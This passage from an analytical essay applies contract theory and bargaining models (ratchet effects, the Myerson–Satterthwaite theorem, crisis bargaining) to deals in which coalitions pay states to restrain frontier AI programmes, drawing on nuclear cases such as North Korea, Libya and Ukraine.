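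The workers in this experiment knew the exact limit and penalty. A government would have to guess how the offering side would respond to its choice, and that uncertainty might make it more or less careful. The result for groups may still apply to states, because a coalition could base its next offer on how a whole group of states behaved. But governments talk to each other constantly, and in the experiment talking brought the ratchet effect back.

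There is less evidence from real workplaces, and it is more mixed. Cardella and Depew report a field experiment by Charles Bellemare and Bruce Shearer in which tree planters worked more slowly during a trial period that could affect their later piece rate. They also cite a study by Hugh Macartney that found lower student performance where teachers' bonuses depended on targets, a pattern consistent with a ratchet effect. But Douglas Allen and Dean Lueck found little sign of a ratchet effect in contracts between landowners and tenant farmers.

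Officials can also have stronger reasons to exaggerate than to hide. *Bureaucrats, Tournament Competition, and Performance Manipulation* finds that the leaders of Chinese cities increasingly overstated economic performance during their first term, most of all in its last year, and that doing so improved their chances of promotion. A leader who wants to look strong at home might reveal an AI programme even if it means worse terms later.

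### Ways to protect a state that has been honest

The most direct remedy is a contract that covers both periods. Laffont and Tirole note that a regulator that could commit itself would offer the same scheme twice, in effect promising not to use what it learns. In the running example, the weak state would then receive 24 for its 8 units in each period. But once the state has revealed that it is weak, the offering side could save 8 by breaking the promise.

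Even when neither side can break a contract alone, both can agree to change it. Once a state has shown that it is capable by choosing the 4-unit package, the offering side would like to buy 6 units from it for 24 in the second period. That raises the offering side's gain from 16 to 18, and the capable state has no reason to object. But a weak state that foresees this amendment has more reason to pose as capable, so the offering side must promise the weak state 28 in the contract for its second 8 units, instead of 24. The offering side's total gain falls from 40 to 39, which is still more than it can get with short contracts.

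The offering side could make its promise of 28 more believable by depositing the money with a neutral bank, which would release it after the state had supplied its second 8 units. A capable state that posed as weak would lose 8 in the first period and could not profit in the second, so it would gain nothing by leaving early. If the full amount were paid at the start, the state would not have to trust the offering side, but a capable state could again pose as weak, take the money and leave.

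Even if the officials negotiating the second deal were forbidden to see which package each state chose in the first, they could infer it from the state's restraint, because giving up 8 units is visibly different from giving up 4. Limiting prices would be more practical. For example, the offering side could promise not to lower any state's payment per unit at renewal. The American manufacturer Lincoln Electric, which Bhaskar mentions, built a reputation for never cutting its piece rates in response to what it learned about its workers.

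A weaker promise may also allow some separation. Laffont and Tirole describe a model by David Baron and David Besanko in which the regulator can't fix future terms but must treat the firm fairly. Full separation in the first period is then possible, though the regulator doesn't always want it.

### Can other states enforce the promise?

Dealing with many states at once could give the offering side a reason to keep its word. In Ekmekci and colleagues' model, a principal makes one-period contracts with a very large number of agents, who can all see whether it keeps its promises. If it cheats an agent who has revealed a low cost, agents who have not yet revealed their costs stop doing so. The principal therefore keeps paying the agents it has identified because it wants to learn about the rest.

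When this works, a few low-cost agents reveal themselves in each period, until eventually all of them have. The principal gives each one generous terms for several periods, then pays only its costs. The principal would prefer to pay the whole reward immediately, since this leaves fewer promises to keep, but a very large first payment would attract high-cost agents who planned to take it and leave.

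In the running example, a newly revealed weak state would supply more than 8 units at 4 per unit, then move to 8 units for 16 after several periods. The package for everyone else would start below 6 units and approach 6 as the weak states left the pool. For patient players, the scheme works only if the value of future revelations exceeds the principal's cost of keeping its promises, including the cost of asking for more than the efficient amount.

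There may be too few states with serious AI programmes for this to work. The model depends on a steady supply of agents who have not yet revealed themselves. With five states, no one would be left to punish a broken promise to the last state to come forward. That state would therefore hesitate, which would leave the fourth with less protection too. Uncertainty about how many hidden programmes remained might help, because the offering side could never be sure that every state had come forward. The states would also have to see each other's terms, so the deals could not be secret.

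Competition between buyers might also protect a state. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, ran an experiment in which able workers could hide their ability from firms. They found substantial ratchet effects without competition, but almost none when firms or workers had to compete. An able worker can take a better offer elsewhere, but a state selling AI restraint may not have that option. A rival coalition benefits from the restraint whoever pays for it, so it may prefer to let someone else pay.

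### The price of long commitments

Research on climate treaties gives a second reason to prefer long deals. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, models countries that negotiate limits on emissions but each decide how much to invest in green technology. The countries are alike and can see each other's technology, so none has a hidden type. Countries still invest less before a negotiation, because a country with plenty of renewable energy can cut emissions cheaply and the others will expect it to accept a tighter limit.

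Countries therefore invest less if treaties are short. They may even end up worse off than with no treaty, particularly when investment is expensive, the technology lasts a long time and many countries are involved.

Something similar could happen with AI restraint. A state could make restraint easier to bear by building its economy around licensed foreign models or moving its engineers to other work. At renewal, the offering side would see that the state had adapted and offer it less. Expecting this, the state might avoid adapting, or keep an expensive research team together mainly to improve its bargaining position. Inspectors would not help, because the state loses out when others can see that it has adapted.

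Long treaties avoid this but lock in terms that may turn out to be wrong. In Harstad's model, the best length depends on how much countries would underinvest before renewal and how uncertain they are about future damage from emissions. The best treaty is shorter when uncertainty is greater. The Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period lasted five years and its second lasted eight. Countries update their pledges under the Paris Agreement every five years.

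In the running example, a little uncertainty is enough to outweigh the benefit of commitment. Suppose both sides know that public news, such as an AI accident or a reassuring safety result, will raise or lower the value of every second-period unit by 2, with equal odds. A fixed two-period menu still gains the offering side 40 on average. Short contracts with full separation at the start now gain 40.5, because the offering side can adjust its second offer to the news. A long contract whose terms changed automatically with the news would gain 42, but negotiators would have to describe the relevant events in advance.

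Harstad prefers a different compromise, in which the old terms stay in force until everyone agrees on new ones. A weak state that had revealed its type could then insist on the 24 it was already getting. This protects it from the ratchet while allowing changes that benefit both sides. In AI deals, however, a state could also insist on keeping outdated terms after its programme had become much more dangerous.

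### When a revealed type goes out of date

The argument so far assumes that a state that is weak in the first period stays weak in the second. If AI capability changes quickly, a state's choice in the first period reveals less about its costs in the second, so the state should lose less by being honest.

Suppose each state has a one in four chance of changing type between two equally weighted periods. After a state chooses the weak package, the offering side thinks it has a 3/4 chance of still being weak, and offers it only 8 units for 16. After a state chooses the capable package, the offering side thinks it is probably still capable, and offers a menu that would give a weak state a rent of about 10.7. A weak state therefore expects to gain 3/4 × 10.7, or about 8, by posing as capable, instead of 12.

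The first payment for 8 units rises to 32, which only just covers a capable state's costs. A capable state that took it would also lose its chance of a rent if it later became weak, so taking the payment and then leaving the deal is no longer worthwhile. The usual packages of 8 and 4 units separate the types whenever the chance that a state's type changes is more than about 15%.

Learning a state's type is now easier, but the information is worth less because types are no longer permanent. The offering side's expected gain in the second period is 21.3, compared with 25 when types are permanent and 20 when it has learned nothing. Its total is 37.3, less than the 38 it would get by offering every state the same package in the first period, so learning is no longer worthwhile.

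Banchio and Yang (2021), in *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Commitment*, reached a similar conclusion about a seller who sets a new price each period for a buyer whose tastes change. They cite earlier work by John Kennan showing that the ratchet effect weakens when tastes are less persistent, so the seller does learn something. But in their main model, which has two periods, the seller never earns more by adjusting prices to what it learns than by announcing all prices in advance, however persistent the buyer's tastes are. Laffont and Tirole likewise found that when types change only slightly, full separation is worse for the regulator than full pooling.

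When contracts are long, changing types are an advantage to the offering side. Banchio and Yang cite Marco Battaglini's result that a patient seller who can commit earns almost as much on average as one who knows the buyer's tastes, provided those tastes are not permanent. The reason is the same as for Kerr's entry fee, which the offering side charges before a state learns its future type. So the states and coalitions able to make long promises could gain most from rapid change.

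Signing early does not always prevent a ratchet if the contracts are short. In Bhaskar's model, neither side knows at first how difficult a job is, and the employer can't see how hard the worker tries. A worker who secretly tries less hard makes the employer think the job is harder than it is, and gets easier terms next time. Similarly, a government could put little effort into adjusting to life without frontier AI and then point to the poor results when the deal came up for renewal.

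Types can change slowly even when technical progress is rapid. If every country's models improve at about the same rate, the state that was ahead last year will probably still be ahead, so its earlier choice remains informative. Leaders' attitudes to AI may also last until a change of government. Types would change faster if a weak state could catch up by copying a released model or stealing one.

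Old information would then be dangerous as well as less useful. In the example with a one in four chance of change, the offering side assumes that a state that was weak earlier is still weak, and bases its second offer on that. A quarter of those states have since become capable and turn the offer down.

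## Can any bargaining procedure always reach a deal when reservation values are private?

In the menus described so far, only the state has a secret, and everyone knows what restraint is worth to the offering side. A real coalition would probably hide the most it was willing to pay, because a state that knew this figure would ask for all of it. When both sides bluff, talks can fail even though some price would have suited them both. Under fairly general conditions, no procedure can prevent every such failure, whether it uses sealed bids, a mediator or more rounds of talks.

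### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied one seller, one buyer and one object that they cannot divide. For AI, the seller would be a state, the object a complete halt to its frontier programme, and the seller's value the state's reservation value. A procedure is efficient if the sale goes through whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does, and never otherwise. The theorem is that no procedure is efficient if four conditions hold:

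- Each side knows its own value but not the other's, and neither value gives any clue to the other.
- The possible values on each side fill a range without gaps, and the two ranges overlap.
- Participation is voluntary, so each side, knowing its own value, must expect to do at least as well as it would by staying away.
- The seller receives exactly what the buyer pays, with no money from outside.

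The model also assumes both sides are risk-neutral. The theorem covers every possible procedure because of the revelation principle, which is also why a menu can replace longer negotiations.

The condition about gaps matters when reasoning with only two types of state. Suppose a state's reservation value is either 1 or 4, and a halt is worth either 0 or 3 to the offering side, all with even odds. A fixed price of 2, which either side may refuse, then produces a deal exactly when one is worthwhile. Myerson and Satterthwaite give this example and add that even a small chance of values in between makes full efficiency impossible. With such a small chance, the price of 2 would still work nearly every time, so the losses can be small even though the theorem rules out a perfect procedure.

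### Why honesty costs more than the deal is worth

The proof adds up the information rents that both sides must receive. Suppose the state's reservation value and the offering side's value for a halt are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

An offering side that values the halt at 0.61 could behave exactly like one that values it at 0.60. It would then get the halt equally often and at the same price, but would value it 0.01 more each time. Its expected gain must therefore be higher by at least 0.01 times the probability of a deal. In an efficient procedure, an offering side with value v gets a deal whenever the state's value is below v, which has probability v. Adding up these increases from 0 to v gives a rent of at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all possible values.

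The same reasoning applies to the state. If its reservation value is v, it must expect a rent of at least (1 − v)²/2, which also averages 1/6. The two rents therefore total 1/3 on average. But a worthwhile deal exists only half the time and is then worth 1/3 on average, so the average gains are 1/6, and an outsider would have to supply the remaining 1/6.

One efficient scheme works only with outside money. Each side reports its value to an outsider, and the deal goes ahead if the offering side's value is higher. The offering side pays the value that the state reported, and the state receives the value that the offering side reported. Neither can gain by lying, because its report affects whether there is a deal but not the price it faces. But each side collects the whole gain from the deal, so the outsider has to cover the difference between what the offering side pays and what the state receives.

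For other distributions, the smallest subsidy that makes an efficient procedure possible is

∫ F(t) × (1 − G(t)) dt

where F(t) is the probability that the state's value is below t, G(t) is the same for the offering side, and the integral runs over the range where the two sets of values overlap. If they don't overlap, no subsidy is necessary.

### What the best procedure achieves

Without a subsidy, the best procedure in this example closes a deal only when the offering side's value exceeds the state's by at least 1/4. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had already studied a simple game that does this. Both sides name a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two prices. Otherwise, there is no deal.

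Both sides shade their prices. The state asks for two thirds of its value plus 1/4, and the offering side bids two thirds of its value plus 1/12. If the state's value is 0.5 and the offering side's is 0.7, for example, the state asks for about 0.58, the offering side bids 0.55, and they miss a deal worth 0.2.

This game yields an average gain of 9/64, or about 84% of the 1/6 available. It misses 44% of the worthwhile deals, but those are the deals with the smallest gains. The table compares it with other procedures for the same range of values.

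| Procedure | Condition for a deal | Share of worthwhile deals made | Share of gains captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient scheme with an outside subsidy of 1/6 | any gap in values | 100% | 100% |
| Both name a price and split the difference | a gap of at least 1/4 | 56% | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | the state's value is below 1/2 and the offering side's above | 50% | 75% |
| Final offer by the offering side | the state's value is less than half the offering side's | 50% | 75% |
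| Mediator that maximises its own profit | a gap of at least 1/2 | 25% | 50% |

The mediator in the last row buys from one side and sells to the other at a higher price, and it makes more money by allowing fewer deals.

### When only one side has a secret

If everyone knows what a halt is worth to the offering side, the theorem no longer applies. A fixed price equal to that value attracts exactly the states whose reservation values are lower, so every worthwhile deal goes through, although the offering side gains nothing. If a halt is known to be worth more than any state's reservation value, the offering side can also gain by setting a price between the highest reservation value and what the halt is worth to it, which every state will accept.

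An offering side that makes the final offer may still choose a price that some states will refuse, because it then pays less to those that accept. Suppose a halt is worth 1 to the offering side and the state's reservation value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An offer of p succeeds with probability p and leaves the offering side with 1 − p, so its expected gain is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 1/2. Half of all states refuse that offer, even though the halt is worth more to the offering side than their reservation values. All of them would have accepted an offer of 1.

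The offering side chooses differently if the halt is worth more to it. When a halt is worth 2, the expected gain is p(2 − p), which is highest at p = 1, so the offering side makes an offer that every state accepts. A coalition that considered frontier AI extremely dangerous might be in this position, and would then have little reason to risk refusal by offering less.

But the two sides' ranges of possible values could also overlap. A government that expects AI to decide its survival might value its programme more than a coalition values stopping it, and a deal would then be inefficient by the theorem's standard. That standard includes only the values of the two negotiating parties. If a halt would also make dozens of other countries safer, the deal could still be worth making.

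### Hidden costs and hidden strength

War is destructive, so there is always a settlement that both countries would prefer to fighting. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) asked whether any bargaining procedure could guarantee peace between two countries dividing a prize. In their model, no court can hold a country to an agreement, so either side can see the proposed terms, reject them and fight. They found that the answer depends on what the countries don't know about each other.

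Suppose two countries both know that the first would win a war 60% of the time, but neither knows the other's costs of fighting. An arbitrator can then propose a division of 60 to 40. Both countries will accept, however low their costs, because each would get the same share from war on average, minus those costs. Any procedure that guarantees peace must give a country the same expected share whatever its costs because, as in Fey and Kenkel's model, it can act as if its costs were different. A country with low costs can therefore do better than one with high costs only under a procedure that carries some risk of war.

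Guaranteeing peace is harder when countries know each other's costs but not each other's strength. Fey and Ramsay's example is the 1973 Arab–Israeli war. Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would defend itself, but they were unsure how well its forces would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

Suppose each country's strength is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and its chance of winning a war is 1/2 plus half the difference in strength. The strongest type faces an opponent whose strength averages 1/2, so it expects to win 75% of the time. If war would cost each country 10% of the prize, the strongest type on either side won't settle for less than 65%. A peaceful procedure has to give every type of a country the same expected share, so both countries would have to get at least 65%, which adds up to at least 130% of the prize.

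A third party could guarantee peace by adding the missing 30%. Without this subsidy, a peaceful procedure exists only if the combined costs of war are at least half the prize. Fey and Ramsay note that when these costs are low, the necessary subsidy can approach the value of the whole prize.

### Which kind of secret is AI capability?

If talks about AI restraint fail, the race usually continues. How much a state's leaders care about their programme resembles the cost of war in this model. If a government is secretly indifferent to winning, that alone does not change the offering side's chance of winning.

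Capability is closer to strength. If a state has a better training method than anyone suspects, it is more likely to win and the offering side is more likely to lose. The offering side has similar secrets, since its companies also hold back their best models. Both sides could therefore refuse reasonable terms because each believes it is ahead.

This may make some failures unavoidable, depending on how much the race would cost. In the example above, a procedure that always reaches a deal exists if each side expects racing to cost it a quarter of the prize. Governments might put the cost at least that high if they feared losing control of advanced AI, but probably not if they worried mainly about the expense of data centres. The model also assumes that each side knows the other's costs, whereas AI negotiations would probably involve secrets about costs as well. Fey and Ramsay leave that combination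 to later research.

Better information about capability would help. If inspections narrowed each side's possible strength to between 0.25 and 0.75, the strongest type would expect to win only 62.5% of the time. A combined cost of a quarter of the prize, instead of half, would then be enough for some procedure to always reach a deal.

### When one side sets the rules

Even if a procedure that guarantees a deal exists, the offering side may not choose it. Suppose only the state knows how strong it is, and the offering side thinks its own chance of winning the race is equally likely to be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Fey and Ramsay's results imply that there is a procedure that always produces a deal if the combined cost of racing is at least 20% of the prize. But an offering side that makes one final offer will offer enough to satisfy every type of state only if the combined cost is at least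 40%. If the cost is between 20% and 40%, it does better on average by offering less and risking refusal.

*Bargaining Power in Crisis Bargaining* (Leventoğlu 2022) studies this problem in general and gives an example in which two countries dispute a prize worth 20. They are equally likely to win a war, which would cost the first country 2 and the second either 1 or 5, with even odds. A peaceful procedure could give each country 10. But if the first country sets the rules, it can offer the second only 6. The second accepts if war would cost it 5 and fights if war would cost it 1, so the first country gets either 14 or 8, for an average of 11 instead of 10.

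The example doesn't quite work, because an offer of 9 would also leave the first country with 11 and would never lead to war. But the conclusion still holds. The first country can raise its average to 11.5 by reducing its offer to 5, so it does best by risking war.

The outcome is different when the side that sets the rules is also the one that knows the balance of strength. If its rival already thinks it is probably strong, it makes the same moderate offer whether it is strong or weak, and the rival accepts. If the rival thinks it is probably weak, a strong country makes a tougher offer that sometimes leads to war, because a weak one would not dare to take that risk. The dividing line is

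d/(d + c)

where d is how much the country's strength changes its chance of winning and c is the combined cost of war. If d and c are equal, a strong country takes the risk whenever its rival puts the chance that it is strong below 1/2, and its tough offer then leads to war half the time.

A coalition with powerful unreleased models might face the same choice if the other state doubted they existed. Since capability is easier to hide than to fake, the coalition could try to remove the doubt by demonstrating a model before making an offer, though that would also reveal something about its methods.

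### Options between a deal and a race

Governments that can't agree on AI restraint have options short of an all-out race, such as tightening export controls or sabotaging each other's data centres. Kenkel and Schram (2023), in *Uncertainty in Crisis Bargaining with Multiple Policy Options*, added such intermediate measures to a model of crisis bargaining. In it, a challenger may do something provocative, such as building a nuclear reactor. The defender, whose strength is private information, can accept this, go to war, or respond with sanctions, a cyberattack or a limited strike.

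When the only choices are war and peace, stronger countries are at least as likely to fight as weaker ones and never end up worse off. Kenkel and Schram show that intermediate measures can reverse both patterns. In one example, a weak defender gets 0.1 from war and 0.05 from a limited attack, so it goes to war. A strong defender gets 0.2 from war but 0.3 from a limited attack, so it avoids war. They compare this to Israel's 2007 strike on a Syrian reactor. Israel disabled Syria's air defences with electronic warfare that would have been useful in a larger conflict but made one unnecessary.

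A stronger defender can also end up with less. In a second example, a weak defender gets 0.5 from a limited attack. The strong defender is worse at limited attacks and does best by going to war, which gives it only 0.4.

Intermediate measures hardly affect whether a fully peaceful procedure exists. The prize still has to cover the challenger's expected payoff from war plus that of the strongest possible defender. But these measures would make refusals harder to interpret. A state that turned down an AI deal might be good at sabotage rather than close to the frontier, and the offering side could waste money by offering more for restraint. In this model, a defender that uses more of these measures must also get better terms when it settles, so a state with skilled hackers might keep them hacking during the talks.

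### Outside money and early signatures

A rich country that felt threatened by both sides' programmes might get around Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem by subsidising an agreement between them. But it could hide how much it was willing to contribute, and if several such countries shared the cost, each would want to understate its fear. The efficient scheme described earlier also invites collusion. If the offering side reported a value of 1 and the state reported 0, the outsider would owe them the largest possible subsidy, which they could split.

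A subsidy also has to give the state a reason to stay in the deal after signing. Compte and Jehiel (2007), in *On Quitting Rights in Mechanism Design*, point out that parties can often quit after signing a contract as well as before, as employees can. A state could collect its subsidy and then restart its programme.

The two sides could also sign before either knows its own value. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet designed procedures that are efficient and need no outside money, but some participants expect to lose once they learn their own values. In the example with values between 0 and 1, if the two sides cover the missing 1/6 equally, each side's expected gain falls by 1/12. A state that then learns its reservation value is above about 0.59 would do better to leave. Kerr's entry fee avoids this problem when only the state's value is private, but here a state that has already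 paid the fee may still expect to lose by continuing.

### Shared claims

Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987), in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, found that an efficient sale is possible if the two sides already share the object. When two business partners split up, one usually buys out the other, but neither knows in advance who will buy. A partner who exaggerates the firm's value might have to buy at a high price, and one who understates it might have to sell at a low one. It therefore takes less money to get honest valuations from partners than from a known buyer and a known seller.

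In this model, partners with equal shares can always separate efficiently, but a single owner can never sell efficiently. Two partners whose values are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 can separate efficiently as long as neither owns more than about 79%.

The closest equivalent for AI would be a jointly owned international project, or a fixed quota of frontier training that two countries had already divided between them. Each country could sell its share or buy the other's. However, sovereignty undermines such arrangements, because a country that hosts the data centres effectively controls the whole project, whatever the treaty says about shares.

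The other difficulty is that a partner can end up worse off in the bidding game that Cramton and colleagues propose. When two equal partners have values between 0 and 1, each bids half the square of its value. The higher bidder takes the whole asset and pays the other the difference between their bids. If one values the asset at 0.8 and the other at 0.5, they bid 0.32 and 0.125, so the loser receives 0.195 for a half share it valued at 0.25. It was willing to play because it expected to gain on average, but a sovereign state that saw this result could keep its half.

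Shared claims also help less when one side has private information that affects what the asset is worth to the other. Moldovanu's survey *How to Dissolve a Partnership* finds that this hidden information is a major obstacle to a deal, whereas the main problem with purely private values is unequal shares. This is a concern for AI because one partner may privately know how powerful the next model will be.

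### Checking one side's claim against the other's

The theorem assumes that one side's value is unrelated to the other's. If the two are related, a mediator can compare what both sides say and punish inconsistent claims. Fey and Ramsay (2008), in *Mechanism design goes to war*, tried this with countries whose expected payoffs from war are linked. Each country privately knows its own payoff, and the two payoffs always add up to less than the whole prize because war is wasteful.

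A mediator could give each country the payoff it claims to expect from war. If the two claims added up to more than the prize, someone must have lied, and the mediator would reduce each country's payoff by the value of the whole prize. A country that expects 0.4 but claims 0.5 would then get 0.5 five times out of six and −0.5 the sixth time, when its rival also expects a lot. Its average would be 0.33, less than the 0.4 it would get by telling the truth. The mediator therefore prevents every war and can keep everything saved by avoiding it.

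This works only if countries can't leave after they see the result, since a country facing a large fine would go to war instead. If they can leave, no procedure guarantees peace in this model without a subsidy. Fey and Ramsay's proof implies that the two settlements would have to total 4/3 of the prize on average. *Veto Constraint in Mechanism Design* (Compte and Jehiel, 2009) concludes more generally that some inefficiency is inevitable if each party keeps a veto and nobody provides a subsidy, however the parties' information is related.

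An AI coalition and a rival state would probably have related information, since each studies the other's models and tries to recruit its researchers. A mediator could use that relationship only if it were powerful enough to punish both sides. Fey and Ramsay suggest that a superpower could do this in other countries' disputes, but the superpowers would probably be the parties in negotiations over frontier AI.

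### Exceptions that depend less on enforcement

The theorem also assumes that each side values an extra dollar the same however much money it has and whether or not it gets the object. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) drops this assumption and shows that efficient trade is possible if private information doesn't affect the parties' preferences too strongly. It is hard to know whether governments would meet that condition, because disagreement about the importance of AI is much of the problem.

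A larger market would help more reliably. A 2015 version of *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites many results showing that trade becomes almost fully efficient as the number of buyers and sellers grows. Cramton and colleagues mention a calculation by Thomas Gresik and Mark Satterthwaite in which six traders on each side were enough to capture more than 99% of the gains. But only a few states have frontier programmes they could be paid to restrain, and one state's restraint is not interchangeable with another's.

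### How much real bargaining loses

Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, measured losses from bargaining in the US wholesale used-car market, where dealers buy from other dealers, rental companies and banks. Each car first goes through an auction with a secret reserve price. If the highest bid falls short of it, the seller and the top bidder negotiate. Larsen had the full sequence of offers for about 265,000 cars.

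Because theory can't predict how such negotiations will go, Larsen estimated buyers' values from the auctions and bounded sellers' values using their responses to the first offer. In about 17% to 24% of negotiations, the buyer valued the car more than the seller did, but they still failed to agree. These cases made up more than half of all failures and lost 12% to 23% of the possible gains.

Very little of this loss was unavoidable, since private information would have cost only about $9 to $59 per car under the best possible procedure. Actual bargaining fell short of that procedure by $377 to $1,123 for cars sold by dealers, and by $223 to $834 for cars from large companies. Larsen suggests several possible reasons, including inefficient strategies and the alternating-offer format itself. The best possible procedure may also be too complicated for anyone to use.

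The choice of mediator also affects how often negotiations end in a deal. Larsen, Lu and Zhang (2021), in *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, studied tens of thousands of used-car negotiations that a third-party company mediated by phone. High-performing mediators were about 22% more likely to close a deal than low-performing ones, because they helped the two sides agree faster, not because they pressed them to continue when they disagreed.

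These figures may not carry over to governments. The auction had already removed buyers with low values, which probably kept the unavoidable loss small. An AI coalition would have no such filter. Car dealers also negotiate constantly and can find another car if talks fail, whereas a coalition negotiating with one of the few states at the frontier would have much less practice and might not get a second chance before that state finished its next model.

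## What has happened when governments paid for restraint or offered menus?

Governments have paid other states to give up nuclear weapons programmes and to leave forests standing, usually through deals negotiated one at a time. Published menus are harder to find, but Britain's energy regulator used one with its network companies for more than a decade. Some of these deals disappointed because the payer had misjudged what it was buying, and others because the other side later cheated.

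### North Korea, 1994

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994. According to *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament* (Benson and Wen 2010), the United States promised two light-water nuclear reactors, shipments of oil, better diplomatic relations and a pledge not to use nuclear weapons against North Korea. In return, North Korea agreed to freeze its weapons programme and let inspectors in.

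When American officials signed the 1994 Agreed Framework, they knew about North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon and knew that international inspectors had found inconsistencies in its account of past nuclear work, but they did not know how much plutonium it had already separated. President Clinton had considered bombing the reactor. Supplying oil and new reactors was much cheaper than the war that officials expected to follow, which they estimated would cost $61 billion and cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties.

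The deal collapsed in 2002, after American officials confronted North Korea with evidence of a secret programme to enrich uranium. The freeze at Yongbyon did not block this second route to a bomb. The promised reactors were also years behind schedule by then. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and, in 2006, tested a nuclear device.

The unknown amount of plutonium was hidden information. The enrichment programme looks more like later cheating, because most accounts date its serious growth to the years after the deal. But if the government always meant to keep a second route to the bomb open, it had also hidden how much it wanted the bomb, so hidden information and later cheating are hard to separate here.

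Reardon (2010), in *Nuclear Bargaining*, still counts the Agreed Framework as a success for inducements. He compared American policy towards North Korea, South Korea and Libya and judged that inducements worked in all three cases. Sanctions worked only against South Korea, an ally, and led the other two to escalate. But the target eventually made a deal in all three cases, so they can't show how often such offers fail. The Agreed Framework lasted eight years, which is a success only by a fairly modest standard.

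### Paying a state that may have nothing to give up

Benson and Wen built their model to explain why a government would pay for disarmament. In the model, one state secretly decides whether to build nuclear weapons, at some cost. It is either "motivated", meaning it values having them, or "normal", meaning it gets nothing from keeping them. The other government knows neither the state's type nor whether it has armed. It can attack, do nothing, or offer to pay for verified disarmament.

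If both sides behave predictably, the government never pays, so the model has no pure-strategy equilibrium with concessions. A state that was sure of being paid wouldn't spend money on weapons, because it could collect the payment by proving that it had none. But a government that was sure the state had no weapons would offer nothing. Payments occur only when the state arms some of the time, so that the government can't be sure whether it has weapons.

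For example, suppose that arming costs 0.1, a motivated state values its weapons at 0.2, and the state is equally likely to be motivated or normal. A motivated state's weapons would do the other government 0.8 of harm, and an attack would be too expensive to consider. In one equilibrium, motivated states arm half the time, normal states never arm, and the government offers 0.2 half the time. The government faces a one in four chance of losing 0.8. Its expected loss of 0.2 equals the offer, so it is indifferent between paying and not paying.

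In three out of four cases, the government pays for weapons that don't exist. A normal state collects 0.1 on average for giving up weapons it neither had nor wanted. This is again the information rent. A motivated state also nets 0.1, whether it arms or not.

In the version that Benson and Wen apply to North Korea, war is a real threat, and the payer sometimes attacks and sometimes offers the motivated state's price. It makes offers only if that price is no higher than the harm it expects from the weapons or from fighting an armed opponent. A state that keeps its rival uncertain may therefore get oil and reactors or be bombed, and on average it could do worse than a state known to be harmless.

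Benson and Wen use the model to explain why the United States paid North Korea in the 1990s but apparently offered India nothing, although American intelligence thought India had enough material for 20 to 25 weapons. They argue that India wanted the bomb more than North Korea did, which would have made it expensive to buy out, and that it worried the United States less. This is plausible, but they did not measure either, so the comparison illustrates the model without testing it.

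*Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity* (Benson and Wen, 2012) compares a game with and without inspectors who can see whether a state has armed. It finds that ambiguity about whether the state has armed brings no gains from extortion that the state could not also get under inspection. The paying government is more willing to pay when it can check, because it is less likely to waste its money. Benson and Wen suggest that this helps explain why only four countries (India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea) were outside the NPT, whose members receive technical assistance.

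### When a programme is worth most as a bargaining chip

In the simple menu, a state that loses more by restraint receives more for each unit of it. The political scientist Tristan Volpe found a different pattern in the nuclear record. To make a bomb, a state must enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel, and few countries have ever built plants that can do either. In *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe, 2017), he argues that a state's bargaining power peaks around when it can first produce either material.

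Early in a nuclear programme, nobody takes the threat to build a bomb very seriously. Past a certain point, the threat becomes more credible, but the promise to stop, which is what the state is selling, becomes less so. A state with a large, mature programme could restart quickly, so it has to accept more intrusive limits before anyone will believe its promise. Scientists and officials also become more attached to a programme as it grows, and more money is committed to it.

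The evidence in *Proliferation Persuasion* (Volpe, 2015) comes from case studies. Japan used its nuclear programme in the 1960s to press the United States to return Okinawa. North Korea was willing to offer restraint in 1994, when its programme was small, but was reluctant to disable a much larger one in 2007. Iran showed that a state with an advanced programme can still reassure others, but only by giving up a lot upfront for modest rewards.

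These are a handful of cases, and North Korea tested a weapon between its two deals, which changed much more than its bargaining position. The tactic also failed to win concessions for many of the states that tried it, according to the publisher's description of *Leveraging Latency* (Volpe, 2023).

*Atomic Inducements* (Volpe, 2017) suggests that a payer should make its offer early. It advises the United States to "buy out" enrichment and reprocessing before an ally has built anything. Volpe thinks this could work for Saudi Arabia or Jordan but probably not for Japan or South Korea, whose civil nuclear industries are mature. The United Arab Emirates and Taiwan had already agreed to forgo both technologies as a condition of American nuclear cooperation, while Washington struggled to persuade Vietnam, Jordan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia to do the same.

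However, a state without plants is also the easiest to overpay, because it may never have intended to build them. Volpe warns that such payments carry a high risk of moral hazard, since other countries could show an interest in enrichment to be paid for dropping it. An early offer is more likely to be accepted and honoured, but the payer learns less about whether the offer was needed.

### Ukraine and Libya

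Ukraine's missiles were unusually easy for the buyers to count, because the Soviet Union had built them and they were recorded under arms control treaties. The lowest price Ukraine would accept, its reservation value, was harder to judge, since nobody outside the government in Kyiv could be sure how seriously it was considering keeping or selling them. Ukraine's private information therefore concerned its reservation value much more than its capability.

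Ukraine then gave up the weapons as promised. Besides the American money, it had received assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia that they would respect its borders. Russia, which had benefited from Ukraine's restraint, broke its word when it seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

Libya gave up its uranium centrifuge programme in 2003 in return for sanctions relief. Western intelligence services already knew a good deal about its supply network, and that October they had intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts. Inspectors later learned that Libya had bought a great deal of equipment, and even a weapon design, but its engineering was weak and it had built little. Much of the equipment was still in crates.

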